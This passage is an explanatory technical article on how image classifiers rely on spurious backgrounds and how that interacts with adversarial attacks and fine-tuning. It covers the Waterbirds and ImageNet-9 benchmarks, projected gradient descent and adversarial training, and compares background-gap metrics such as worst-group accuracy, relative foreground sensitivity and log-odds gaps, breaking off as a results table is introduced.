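# Spurious background correlations and the robustness of fine-tuned image classifiers

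## What are spurious backgrounds, adversarial attacks and fine-tuning?

An image classifier is a program, nowadays almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "waterbird" to a picture. It learns from labelled example pictures, and some of what it learns may be about the background rather than the object. Using the background tends to raise accuracy on ordinary photographs but cause errors when an object appears somewhere unusual. Classifiers also have a second weakness that seems unrelated at first. An attacker can often make one fail by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Most people build a classifier by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large general collection of pictures and adapting it to a narrower task.

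In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a task in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. They fine-tuned a ResNet50, a standard image network, until it labelled every training picture correctly. On new pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set. On the worst combination, its accuracy was 60.0%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

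### Core and spurious features

A core feature, here the bird, is a part or property of the image that determines the label. A spurious feature, here the water or trees behind the bird, predicts the label in the training data without determining it. A spurious feature can reflect a real pattern. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it fails when the cow is on a beach (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists more serious cases, including pneumonia-detection networks that relied on the metal tokens particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

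Ordinary training picks up such features because of what it minimises:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ is the network's adjustable weights, x is a picture, y is its label, and the loss ℓ penalizes wrong or unsure answers. No term in the formula depends on why a pattern predicts the label. The rule "water means waterbird" gets 95% of the training pictures right, so weights that encode it lower the average loss. An ordinary test doesn't expose the problem either. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation that also holds in the test pictures improves the test score.

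Backgrounds can have a head start as well. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and recorded its output every few passes through the data, for whole pictures, for the birds alone and for the backgrounds alone. The response to the backgrounds settled much faster than the response to the birds. In a simplified model of training they prove that the spurious feature wins the early phase when

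$$\beta_s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

where the two β's are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature and α is the share of training pictures in which they agree. At α = 0.95 the background need only be about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. At α = 0.5 the left side is zero and the condition cannot hold. The paper leaves "strength" without a strict definition, so the inequality is a guide to what matters rather than something one could check on a folder of photographs.

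In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on whether two inputs are equal, but a third input, the shortcut, nearly always agrees with the label. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then hinders learning of the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy on the exceptions, where the shortcut disagrees with the label, tends to zero. The proof requires these exceptions to become vanishingly rare. When they remain a constant share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, while keeping the shortcut.

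A preference for easy features is not always harmful, because the core feature is sometimes the dominant one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows this using handwritten digits and a single pixel that indicates the label. Plain gradient descent did better than Muon, another method for updating the weights, when the pixel was faint, and worse when it was bright.

A network that relies on the background can still learn to recognize the bird. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 on the bird task, its worst-group accuracy (the lowest over all combinations of label and background) was 73.8%. It rose to 93.7% when they put the test birds on plain grey. Even when every training bird had appeared on its usual background, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. The network had learned both the bird and the background, but its last layer gave the background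 too much weight.

The effect persists in current networks. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects pasted onto backgrounds that varied in similarity to the object's own class. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the most dissimilar backgrounds than on the most similar ones. When given only a background with the object painted out, six representative models predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

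### Attacks, budgets and norms

An adversarial attack is a change to a picture, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), adding an imperceptibly small pattern to a photograph changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image network of the time. The size of the change must be limited. As *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could then identify what it showed.

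The attack budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm is the way of measuring its size. A picture of three pixels is enough to show how the common norms differ. Let the pixels have brightness 0.50, 0.40 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a toy classifier compute

score = 2 × (first pixel) + (second pixel) − 2 × (third pixel)

and answer "waterbird" whenever the score is positive. The score is 0.12. The attacker wants it below zero and has a budget of 0.03.

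| Norm | Size of a change | A strongest attack at ε = 0.03 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.47, 0.40, 0.64 | 0.06 |
| l2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.48, 0.39, 0.66 | 0.03 |
| l-infinity | Largest change to any one pixel | 0.47, 0.37, 0.67 | −0.03 |

Under l1, the best attack puts the whole change into one pixel with the largest weight. Under l2, it changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, and under l-infinity it changes every pixel by the full 0.03. Only the l-infinity attack succeeds here. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, stress that under l1 or l2, changing one feature reduces how much the attacker can change the others, whereas under l-infinity it does not.

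The same budget therefore allows different amounts of change in different norms. The l-infinity change in the table has an l2 size of 0.03 × √3, or about 0.052. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) compares the two norms by multiplying the l-infinity budget by √d, where d is the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388, and an l-infinity budget of 1/255 corresponds to an l2 budget of roughly 1.5.

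### Projected gradient descent

In the toy classifier each pixel has a fixed weight. In a real network the influence of a pixel depends on all the others, so the attacker proceeds in small steps and recalculates after each one. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Under the l-infinity norm it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
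2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a chosen number of rounds.

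(The attack climbs the loss. The name says "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) use a budget of 1/255, a step of 0.25/255 and 15 rounds. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so the attacker may shift each value by at most one level. Four steps in one direction exhaust the budget, and the remaining rounds matter only because the gradient can change sign. The attack cut the accuracy of their networks fine-tuned on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, from about 90% to about 10%. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the whole budget in one step. Its designers meant it to be fast rather than optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes, and taking many smaller steps gave better results.

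Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after the attacker has made the permitted changes, so it depends on the attack. One of Mądry and colleagues' networks, tested on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset with a budget of 8 brightness levels, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. It scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, and even a strong one gives only an upper limit on accuracy against the worst permitted change. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around the same picture and kept getting nearly the same loss, which supports using PGD as a yardstick. From this they conjectured, but did not prove, that other attacks using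 gradients would not find much worse changes.

### Adversarial training

The most common defence puts the attack inside the training. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pictures as they are, adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

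In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss L the most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the trainer runs a few rounds of PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered pictures with their correct labels. PGD must start afresh on the next batch because the network has changed.

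Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each PGD step requires a new gradient, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on these images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Adversarial training also uses a fixed norm and budget, so resistance to changes outside them has to be tested separately.

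### Pretraining, full fine-tuning and linear probing

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general dataset before adapting it to the task at hand. It is convenient to think of the result in two parts. The backbone turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and a last layer, often called the head, turns the features into a label. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole as

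$$f(x) = v^{\top} g_B(x)$$

with B for the weights of the backbone and v for those of the head. The new task needs a new head. Linear probing trains only v and leaves B exactly as pretraining left it. Full fine-tuning starts from the same B but updates B and v together. (Several methods in between update a small selection of weights.)

Full fine-tuning is usually more accurate than linear probing on pictures like those in the training set. Over ten datasets, Kumar and colleagues found an average accuracy of 85% for full fine-tuning and 83% for linear probing. On test pictures that differed from the training pictures, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%. Their explanation is that the head starts out random, and the backbone changes while the head is still learning. Training changes the features of pictures like the training pictures but leaves other features nearly as they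 were, so the finished head doesn't suit pictures that differ from the training set. Training the head first and then the whole network largely avoids this problem, and was more accurate than either method on both kinds of test.

A linear probe cannot remove the background from the features, only change how much weight it gets. Moayeri and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and trained only a last layer on the bird task so that their adversarially trained networks would stay resistant to attacks.

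### Two kinds of change, four measurements

When a waterbird appears in a forest instead of on water, the background pixels change greatly but the bird stays the same, and nobody has chosen the forest with the classifier in mind. Researchers call this a natural shift, even when they create it by cutting and pasting. In an adversarial shift, an attacker uses the network's gradients to choose slight changes to the pixels, and may change every pixel, including those of the bird. Robustness to one kind of shift does not guarantee robustness to the other, although some researchers have traced adversarial vulnerability to spurious features.

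The boundary between spurious backgrounds and adversarial attacks is not sharp, because an attacker can also choose the background. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of the objects they tested, some background made a network predict the background's class. Such an attack has no limit on how much a pixel may change, and "accuracy under attack" does not cover it.

To study both shifts together, one needs pictures that differ only in whether the background is informative. Xiao and colleagues supply them in ImageNet-9, a nine-class set of composite photographs. With matching backgrounds, each object stands on a background from another image of its own class. With randomised backgrounds, the background comes from a randomly chosen class and carries no information about the label. Testing each kind with and without an attack gives four basic measurements:

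| | Unaltered pixels | Attacked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Matching backgrounds | Clean accuracy when object and background agree | Accuracy under attack when object and background agree |
| Randomised backgrounds | Clean accuracy when only the object is informative | Accuracy under attack when only the object is informative |

Moayeri and colleagues made all four measurements on pretrained networks. They fine-tuned one copy of each network on pictures with matching backgrounds and another on pictures with randomised backgrounds, then tested each copy on new pictures with the same kind of background. They attacked each adversarially trained backbone using the same norm and budget as in its pretraining. The two rows of the table come from different classifiers, so a difference between them reflects both what each copy learned and which clues its test pictures contained.

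## How is the gap between matching and mismatching backgrounds measured?

Researchers measure the gap by showing a classifier the same objects on matching and mismatching backgrounds and subtracting one accuracy from the other. The result can be misleading if the two sets of pictures differ in more than their backgrounds, and a gap of the same size can mean different things for classifiers that are not equally accurate.

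### The pictures in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues started from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 narrow classes. Their method needs photographs with a bounding box, a rectangle that marks where the object is, and too few ImageNet photographs have one for the narrow classes to be used separately. They therefore merged 370 of the classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class has 5,045 training photographs and 450 test photographs.

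A bounding box is too crude for moving an object to a new background, so they used GrabCut, a standard algorithm that finds the object's outline. They discarded photographs that had more than one bounding box, that would lose half or more of the box in cropping, or on which GrabCut failed. They also checked the test pictures by hand and removed cut-outs that missed the object or included much of the old background. They did not check the training pictures this way, so some training cut-outs probably keep a patch of their original background, which matches the label even when the new background does not.

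Each new background comes from another photograph, so the object in that photograph must be removed first. Xiao and colleagues took the largest horizontal or vertical strip outside the object's bounding box, tiled the whole picture with copies of it, and used the tiling to fill the hole where the object had been. The result is crude, but they avoided neural networks that fill holes more convincingly because such a network may have learned that flowers tend to have insects on them, and could fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

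They made eight versions of each picture in this way, counting the original:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| ORIGINAL | As photographed | As photographed |
| MIXED-SAME | Cut out and pasted | From a random picture of the same class |
| MIXED-RAND | Cut out and pasted | From a random picture of a random class |
| MIXED-NEXT | Cut out and pasted | From a random picture of the next class on the list |
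| ONLY-FG | Cut out | Black |
| NO-FG | Black silhouette | As photographed |
| ONLY-BG-B | Black rectangle | As photographed |
| ONLY-BG-T | Covered with tiled background | As photographed |

The matching backgrounds come from MIXED-SAME and the randomised ones from MIXED-RAND. MIXED-NEXT is less suitable than MIXED-RAND because its backgrounds still carry information about the object's class. Each background comes from the class after the object's, and a network trained on these images could learn that pattern.

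MIXED-RAND assigns backgrounds at random, so some of them still match. If all nine classes are equally likely to supply the background, about one picture in nine gets a matching one, and the drop in accuracy from MIXED-SAME to MIXED-RAND is then eight ninths of the drop to backgrounds that never match. Some of the other backgrounds will closely resemble matching ones, since two kinds of animal may live in the same sort of place. Bersch and colleagues showed experimentally that accuracy depends on how dissimilar the new background is.

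### Why the original photographs are the wrong comparison

Comparing MIXED-RAND with the original photographs would overstate the effect of mismatched backgrounds, because accuracy falls even when an object is moved to another background of its own class. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% on matching backgrounds and 76.3% on randomised ones. Of the 19.9-point drop from the originals to randomised backgrounds, 13.9 points are lost even when the new background's class matches, and only 6.0 depend on whether it does.

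Part of the 13.9 points comes from the editing. Pasted objects have rough edges and may keep bits of their original backgrounds, and both defects are rare in the ordinary photographs used to train the network. MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND contain the same pasted objects with the same defects, so subtracting the accuracy on one from the accuracy on the other largely cancels the effect of the editing.

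Object size is a third problem. Fish and vehicles fill different shares of a photograph, so size alone is a clue to the class, and a black or tiled rectangle reveals the size of the object it covers. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black, so it had never seen a background. It still reached about 23% accuracy on the background-only pictures, where guessing would give 11%. A network trained on randomised backgrounds reached about 15%. Accuracy on background-only pictures therefore somewhat overstates how well a network can identify the class from scenery.

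In the mixed versions, the pasted object stays the same size whatever the background, so its size cannot produce a gap. The background may still give a small clue to the class, because it comes from a tiled picture where the seams of the filled rectangle can be visible, and in MIXED-SAME that rectangle has a size typical of the right class. Nobody has measured how much of the gap this accounts for, but the 15% figure suggests it is little.

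### The pictures in Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues did not need GrabCut to make Waterbirds, because they took their bird photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, a species classification dataset that includes an outline of each bird. They count seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Water backgrounds show an ocean or natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

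In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird is on its usual background, so the 56 waterbirds on land are the remaining 5% of about 1,100 waterbirds. There are more than three times as many landbirds, of which roughly 180 are over water. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear over land and half over water, because the training proportions would leave too few pictures of the rare combinations to measure accuracy reliably. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 5,794 test pictures and 1,199 validation pictures, the latter of which experimenters use to choose training settings.

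The validation set has the same even split, which makes the benchmark easier than real life. Ordinary data collection would produce a validation set as lopsided as the training set, and Sagawa and colleagues expected this to make choosing hyperparameters for the rare combinations harder and noisier.

Two versions of the training set are in use. *AIM* (2025) uses both the 95% version and a 100% version, in which every training bird appears on a matching background. Results on the two are not comparable, which is why the two worst-group accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues in the first section differ so much.

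Waterbirds gaps and ImageNet-9 gaps are not comparable either. Waterbirds has only two classes, so every bird off its usual background appears on the background of the other class. The background is then always misleading, as in MIXED-NEXT, whereas in MIXED-RAND it can come from any of the eight other classes or from the correct one.

*SpurLens* (2025) also raises the concern that language models that accept images may err on Waterbirds because the pasted pictures look odd, rather than because of a spurious correlation. This is less of a concern for a classifier fine-tuned on Waterbirds, because it has trained on thousands of pasted birds, and the matching and mismatching test pictures look equally artificial. The benchmark is still widely used. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests on it, as does *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026),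 which adds ImageNet-9 as a further check.

### The background gap of one model

Write A(f, D) for the share of pictures in a test set D that classifier f labels correctly. Let S be the test set with matching backgrounds and R the one with randomised backgrounds. The background gap of f is

$$\mathrm{BG}(f) = A(f, S) - A(f, R)$$

Both tests use the same classifier, with the same weights, on the same objects. A gap well above zero is therefore good evidence that the background affects the classifier's answers.

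This gap is an average, so it does not separate images where a matching background helped from those where a mismatching one hurt. To examine individual images, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on the original photographs and compared its answers on the original photograph, on the object over a randomised background, and on the background alone. The network needed the background to answer correctly on about 35% of the photographs, and the background caused it to answer incorrectly on about 3%.

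The relative gap divides by the accuracy on matching backgrounds:

$$\mathrm{RelBG}(f) = \frac{A(f, S) - A(f, R)}{A(f, S)}$$

The relative gap is the net share of correct answers lost when the backgrounds become random. Moayeri and colleagues report it because adversarially trained networks start out less accurate and so have, as they put it, less accuracy to drop from. They found a relative gap of 9.7% for an ordinarily trained ResNet50 and 18.9% for one with strong adversarial training. Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy corrects for that accuracy only if losses are proportional to it, and there is no general reason why they should be.

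### The gap between two models

Now take two classifiers. Train f_S on pictures with matching backgrounds and f_R on pictures with randomised backgrounds, and test each on new pictures of the kind it knows. The two-model gap is

$$\mathrm{TM} = A(f_S, S) - A(f_R, R)$$

The two-model gap measures how much more accurate a classifier can be when informative backgrounds are available both in training and in use. It differs from the background gap, which is measured on one model, but researchers confuse the two. In their main experiments, Moayeri and colleagues compute the one-model gap, which they call "Background Gap", for networks pretrained on ImageNet. They don't fine-tune these networks, but map their 1,000 possible answers to the nine broad classes. In an appendix, they use the same name for the two-model gap between the fine-tuned copies described in the first section.

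How far apart the two can be is clear from networks that Xiao and colleagues trained from scratch on the different versions of ImageNet-9. Their full table covers every pairing of training and test version, but four of its entries are enough here:

| | Tested on matching | Tested on randomised | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on matching | 74.40% | 51.36% | 23.04 points |
| Trained on randomised | 71.33% | 71.53% | −0.20 points |

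The network trained on matching backgrounds loses 23.0 points when the backgrounds become random, while the other network loses none. The two-model gap is the difference between the diagonal entries of the table, 74.40 − 71.53, or 2.9 points.

To see why it is so small, add and subtract the accuracy of the first network on randomised backgrounds:

$$\mathrm{TM} = \underbrace{[A(f_S, S) - A(f_S, R)]}_{23.04} - \underbrace{[A(f_R, R) - A(f_S, R)]}_{20.17} = 2.87$$

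The first bracket is the background gap of f_S. The second is the accuracy gained on randomised test images by training on randomised backgrounds. Because the backgrounds in its training images carry no information, the second network learns to rely on the object alone, and it does nearly as well as the first network does with object and background together. The 2.9-point difference therefore understates how much the first network depends on backgrounds by a factor of eight.

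The two-model gap can also be misread in the other direction. If the object alone were too ambiguous to classify reliably, f_R would do badly and the gap would be large because the task is hard without backgrounds. The gap can therefore be large for a classifier that uses backgrounds sensibly and small for one whose accuracy drops sharply when backgrounds change.

The −0.2 figure is too small to show a real preference for random backgrounds. With 4,050 test pictures, sampling alone gives an accuracy near 72% a 95% margin of about ±1.4 points. The 2.9-point difference is larger than sampling error usually is, but the table gives only one figure per combination and does not show how much results vary between training runs. Two networks trained on identical data also differ slightly, and this affects a two-model gap but not a one-model gap.

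### Majority, minority and worst group

Waterbirds has no randomised version, so researchers compare groups of test pictures. Following Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, a group is a combination of label and background, which gives four. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, because most training pictures are of these kinds. The other two are the minority groups. Moayeri and colleagues pool each pair and report

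$$\mathrm{MM}(f) = A(f, \text{majority}) - A(f, \text{minority})$$

This is the closest measure of a background gap that Waterbirds offers, and it is again computed from a single model. However, pooling can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of landbirds on water right and 60% of waterbirds on land, and there are three landbirds for every waterbird. The pooled minority accuracy is then 82.5%, which is 22.5 points higher than the accuracy for waterbirds on land.

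Worst-group accuracy avoids the pooling:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{(y,\,a)} A(f, \text{pictures with label } y \text{ and background } a)$$

Liu and colleagues report worst-group error, the highest error rate over the groups, which is one minus worst-group accuracy. The measure is useful because classifiers with similar average accuracy can differ widely on rare groups. The ResNet50 from the first section averaged 97.3% but scored 60.0% on its worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues added a heavy penalty on large weights, the average was still 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. When they instead stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

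Worst-group accuracy can be low even when the background is not the cause. Waterbirds are the rarer label, so a classifier might do badly on them on any background. Checking whether the background matters requires comparing accuracy for waterbirds on land and on water, but worst-group accuracy gives only the lowest group's result. The minimum of several noisy estimates also tends to be lower than the true minimum, especially when groups are small.

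Worst-group accuracy is useful only where the groups differ. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, set three conditions for a benchmark: an ordinarily trained network should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, methods meant to fix the problem should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank those methods much as similar benchmarks do. Waterbirds met all three conditions, while another benchmark, ImageNetBG, met none. The standard deviation of accuracy between groups was only 0.65 points on ImageNetBG, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

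ImageNetBG consists of the unedited photographs from a larger edition of ImageNet-9. Bell and colleagues scored it by worst-group accuracy and did not use the pasted versions. Their conclusion therefore does not apply to the background gap between MIXED-SAME and MIXED-RAND, but it does rule out using the unedited photographs as a substitute.

They also wanted to know how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious feature. For this they compare two networks on the worst group, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained with extra weight on the rare groups:

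$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary network})}$$

K was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.01 for ImageNetBG. Adding noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds lowered K, and adding noise to the birds raised it. K therefore depends on how easy the background is to learn compared with the bird, as well as on how often the two agree. It describes a dataset together with a type of network and cannot be used to compare two finished classifiers. Even though Waterbirds has a good score, results on it may not carry over to other datasets. Of the 22 repair methods considered, the one that did best on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

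### Noise instead of new backgrounds

Another method is to add noise to the background instead of replacing it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with the object outlined in each. They add random noise to either the object or the background and measure accuracy each time. If a classifier depends mainly on the object, noise on the object should reduce accuracy more than noise on the background.

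Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

The numerator of RFS is the difference between the accuracies under the two kinds of noise, and the denominator is the largest difference possible for a classifier with average accuracy ā. If ā is below one half, the difference is largest when one accuracy is 0 and the other is 2ā. If ā is above one half, it is largest when the accuracies are 1 and 2ā − 1, which differ by 2(1 − ā). RFS therefore ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that the object matters more.

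The division can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. A classifier with 95% accuracy under background noise and 85% under object noise has a difference of 10 points out of a possible 20, so its RFS is 0.5. Another with 60% and 40% has a difference of 20 points out of a possible 100, so its RFS is 0.2. The second depends more on the object according to the plain difference, but the first does according to RFS. The plain difference is misleading for classifiers that tolerate noise well, because they stay accurate under both kinds of noise and the difference is small whichever part of the image they rely on.

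Moayeri, Pope and colleagues used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and ten trials per picture at each level. They adapted each backbone to the ten classes by linear probing. All the resulting classifiers were at least 90% accurate on clean pictures, so differences in clean accuracy had little effect on the results. They acknowledge that some of the test photographs had been in the pretraining data. Larger objects also receive more noise in total, but the results were similar when they held the total constant.

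Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, use a measure closely related to RFS, called relative core sensitivity, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They had no object outlines for so many photographs, so they took the five internal features of an adversarially trained network that best predicted each class and asked paid workers whether each feature belonged to the object, a separate object or the background. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature, the workers judged 4,370 core and 630 spurious. The areas of a picture where a core feature is active form the core region, which the researchers widen because it often doesn't cover the whole object.

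Core accuracy, acc(C), is the accuracy with noise everywhere outside the core region. Spurious accuracy, acc(S), is the accuracy with noise inside it. The formula has the same shape as before:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} - \mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}, \qquad \bar{a} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}^{(C)} + \mathrm{acc}^{(S)}}{2}$$

A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on this dataset had a core accuracy of 52.0% and a spurious accuracy of 12.1%, giving an RCS of about 0.62. Computing RCS requires no fine-tuning because pretrained networks already predict the 1,000 classes. Core accuracy can also differ between networks with similar accuracy on clean images. For example, EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on clean images but 9.2 points apart in core accuracy.

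The core regions are less certain than outlines. They mark what one adversarially trained network responded to, as judged by a majority vote of five workers, who were not asked about features that the network ignored. For 15 classes, all five features were judged spurious, so these classes have no core region to test and are excluded. Comparisons between adversarially trained networks and others would be better if the regions did not come from an adversarially trained network.

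RFS and RCS share a more basic limit, which is that they measure sensitivity to damage in a region. Noise destroys detail but leaves broad colours and layout, so it may hardly affect a classifier that relies on blue in the lower half of the image. Xiao and colleagues found that blurred backgrounds, which have also lost their detail, still helped ordinary networks. Noise beside an object may also disrupt a classifier that doesn't use the background as a clue, because it wasn't trained on such images. Only changing the background tests whether the background's class matters, so the background gap is a more direct measure of reliance on spurious correlations.

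Accuracy also misses any change too small to turn a right answer into a wrong one. To catch those, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues compute a version of RFS for single pictures, in which the probability of the correct class takes the place of accuracy. Wang and Lu go a step further back, to the scores (logits) that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. For a cue q, such as the background, they take

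$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$$

where c is the class the network chose for the picture x, z_c is its score, and the second term is the score for the same picture without the cue. A positive value means that the cue supported the answer, whether or not the answer changes without it. The number needs some care, because adding the same constant to the scores of all classes changes z_c but leaves every probability as it was.

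### Gaps at different levels of accuracy

Accuracy has a ceiling at 100%, and close to the ceiling there is little room for improvement. A common way to allow for this is to convert accuracy p to log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The same shift in log-odds produces different background gaps at different starting accuracies. Suppose that matching backgrounds raise the log-odds of two classifiers' accuracy by 0.5. The first goes from 95% (log-odds 2.94) to 96.9%, a gap of 1.9 points, and the second goes from 50% (log-odds 0) to 62.2%, a gap of 12.2 points.

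The table has these two cases, two cases with equal absolute gaps, and the two comparisons from the worked example above.

| Accuracy with randomised backgrounds | Accuracy with matching backgrounds | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.0% | 96.9% | 1.9 points | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 points | 19.7% | 0.50 |
| 85.0% | 95.0% | 10.0 points | 10.5% | 1.21 |
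| 45.0% | 55.0% | 10.0 points | 18.2% | 0.40 |
| 51.36% (trained on matching) | 74.40% (same network) | 23.0 points | 31.0% | 1.01 |
| 71.53% (trained on randomised) | 74.40% (other network) | 2.9 points | 3.9% | 0.15 |

The relative gap does not solve the problem, and it makes it worse in the first two rows. The absolute gaps there differ by a factor of about six, but the relative gaps differ by a factor of ten because the less accurate classifier's gap is divided by a smaller number. In the next two rows, the absolute gaps are equal, the relative gap is larger for the weaker classifier, and the log-odds gap is three times as large for the stronger one. We therefore have to choose a scale before we can say which of these two classifiers depends more on its background. The choice does not matter in the worked example, where the background gap is far larger than the two-model gap on every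 scale.

This problem especially affects comparisons between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, because an attack can easily take a classifier from 95% to 50%. If a matching background raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5 in both conditions, the gap would be 1.9 points on unaltered images and 12.2 points under attack. The larger gap under attack would not show that the background gives any special protection.

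Log-odds may not be the right scale either, because a shift in the log-odds of an average accuracy need not equal the shift for individual pictures. If every picture has a 50% chance of being classified correctly, raising the log-odds of each by 0.5 increases the average accuracy to 62.2%. If half the pictures have a 99% chance and the other half a 1% chance, the average is also 50%, but the same increase raises it only to 50.5%, because probabilities near 0 or 1 change little. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can therefore gain quite different amounts of accuracy from the same increase in log-odds.

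Log-odds also exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 99.0% to 99.5% is a shift of 0.70, which is larger than the shifts in the first two rows of the table, but it amounts to about 20 images in the ImageNet-9 test set. Log-odds don't account for guessing either, which gives 11% accuracy with nine classes and 50% with two. Studies should therefore report the accuracies for each training set and each test set. Readers can calculate all three kinds of gap from the accuracies, but they can't recover the accuracies from a gap.

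## How do training backgrounds change clean accuracy?

When a classifier is tested on objects against backgrounds that don't match those in training, the accuracy it loses depends most on whether any training image showed an object off its usual background. The loss also depends on the classifier's pretraining and on whether and how fine-tuning changes the backbone's features.

### Training and testing on every version of ImageNet-9

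Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of the eight versions of ImageNet-9. They trained a ninth on IN-9L, a set about four times as large that also includes photographs without a usable bounding box. They tested all nine networks on all nine test sets. In the table, each row is a training set, each column is a test set, and each entry is the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 11.1%.

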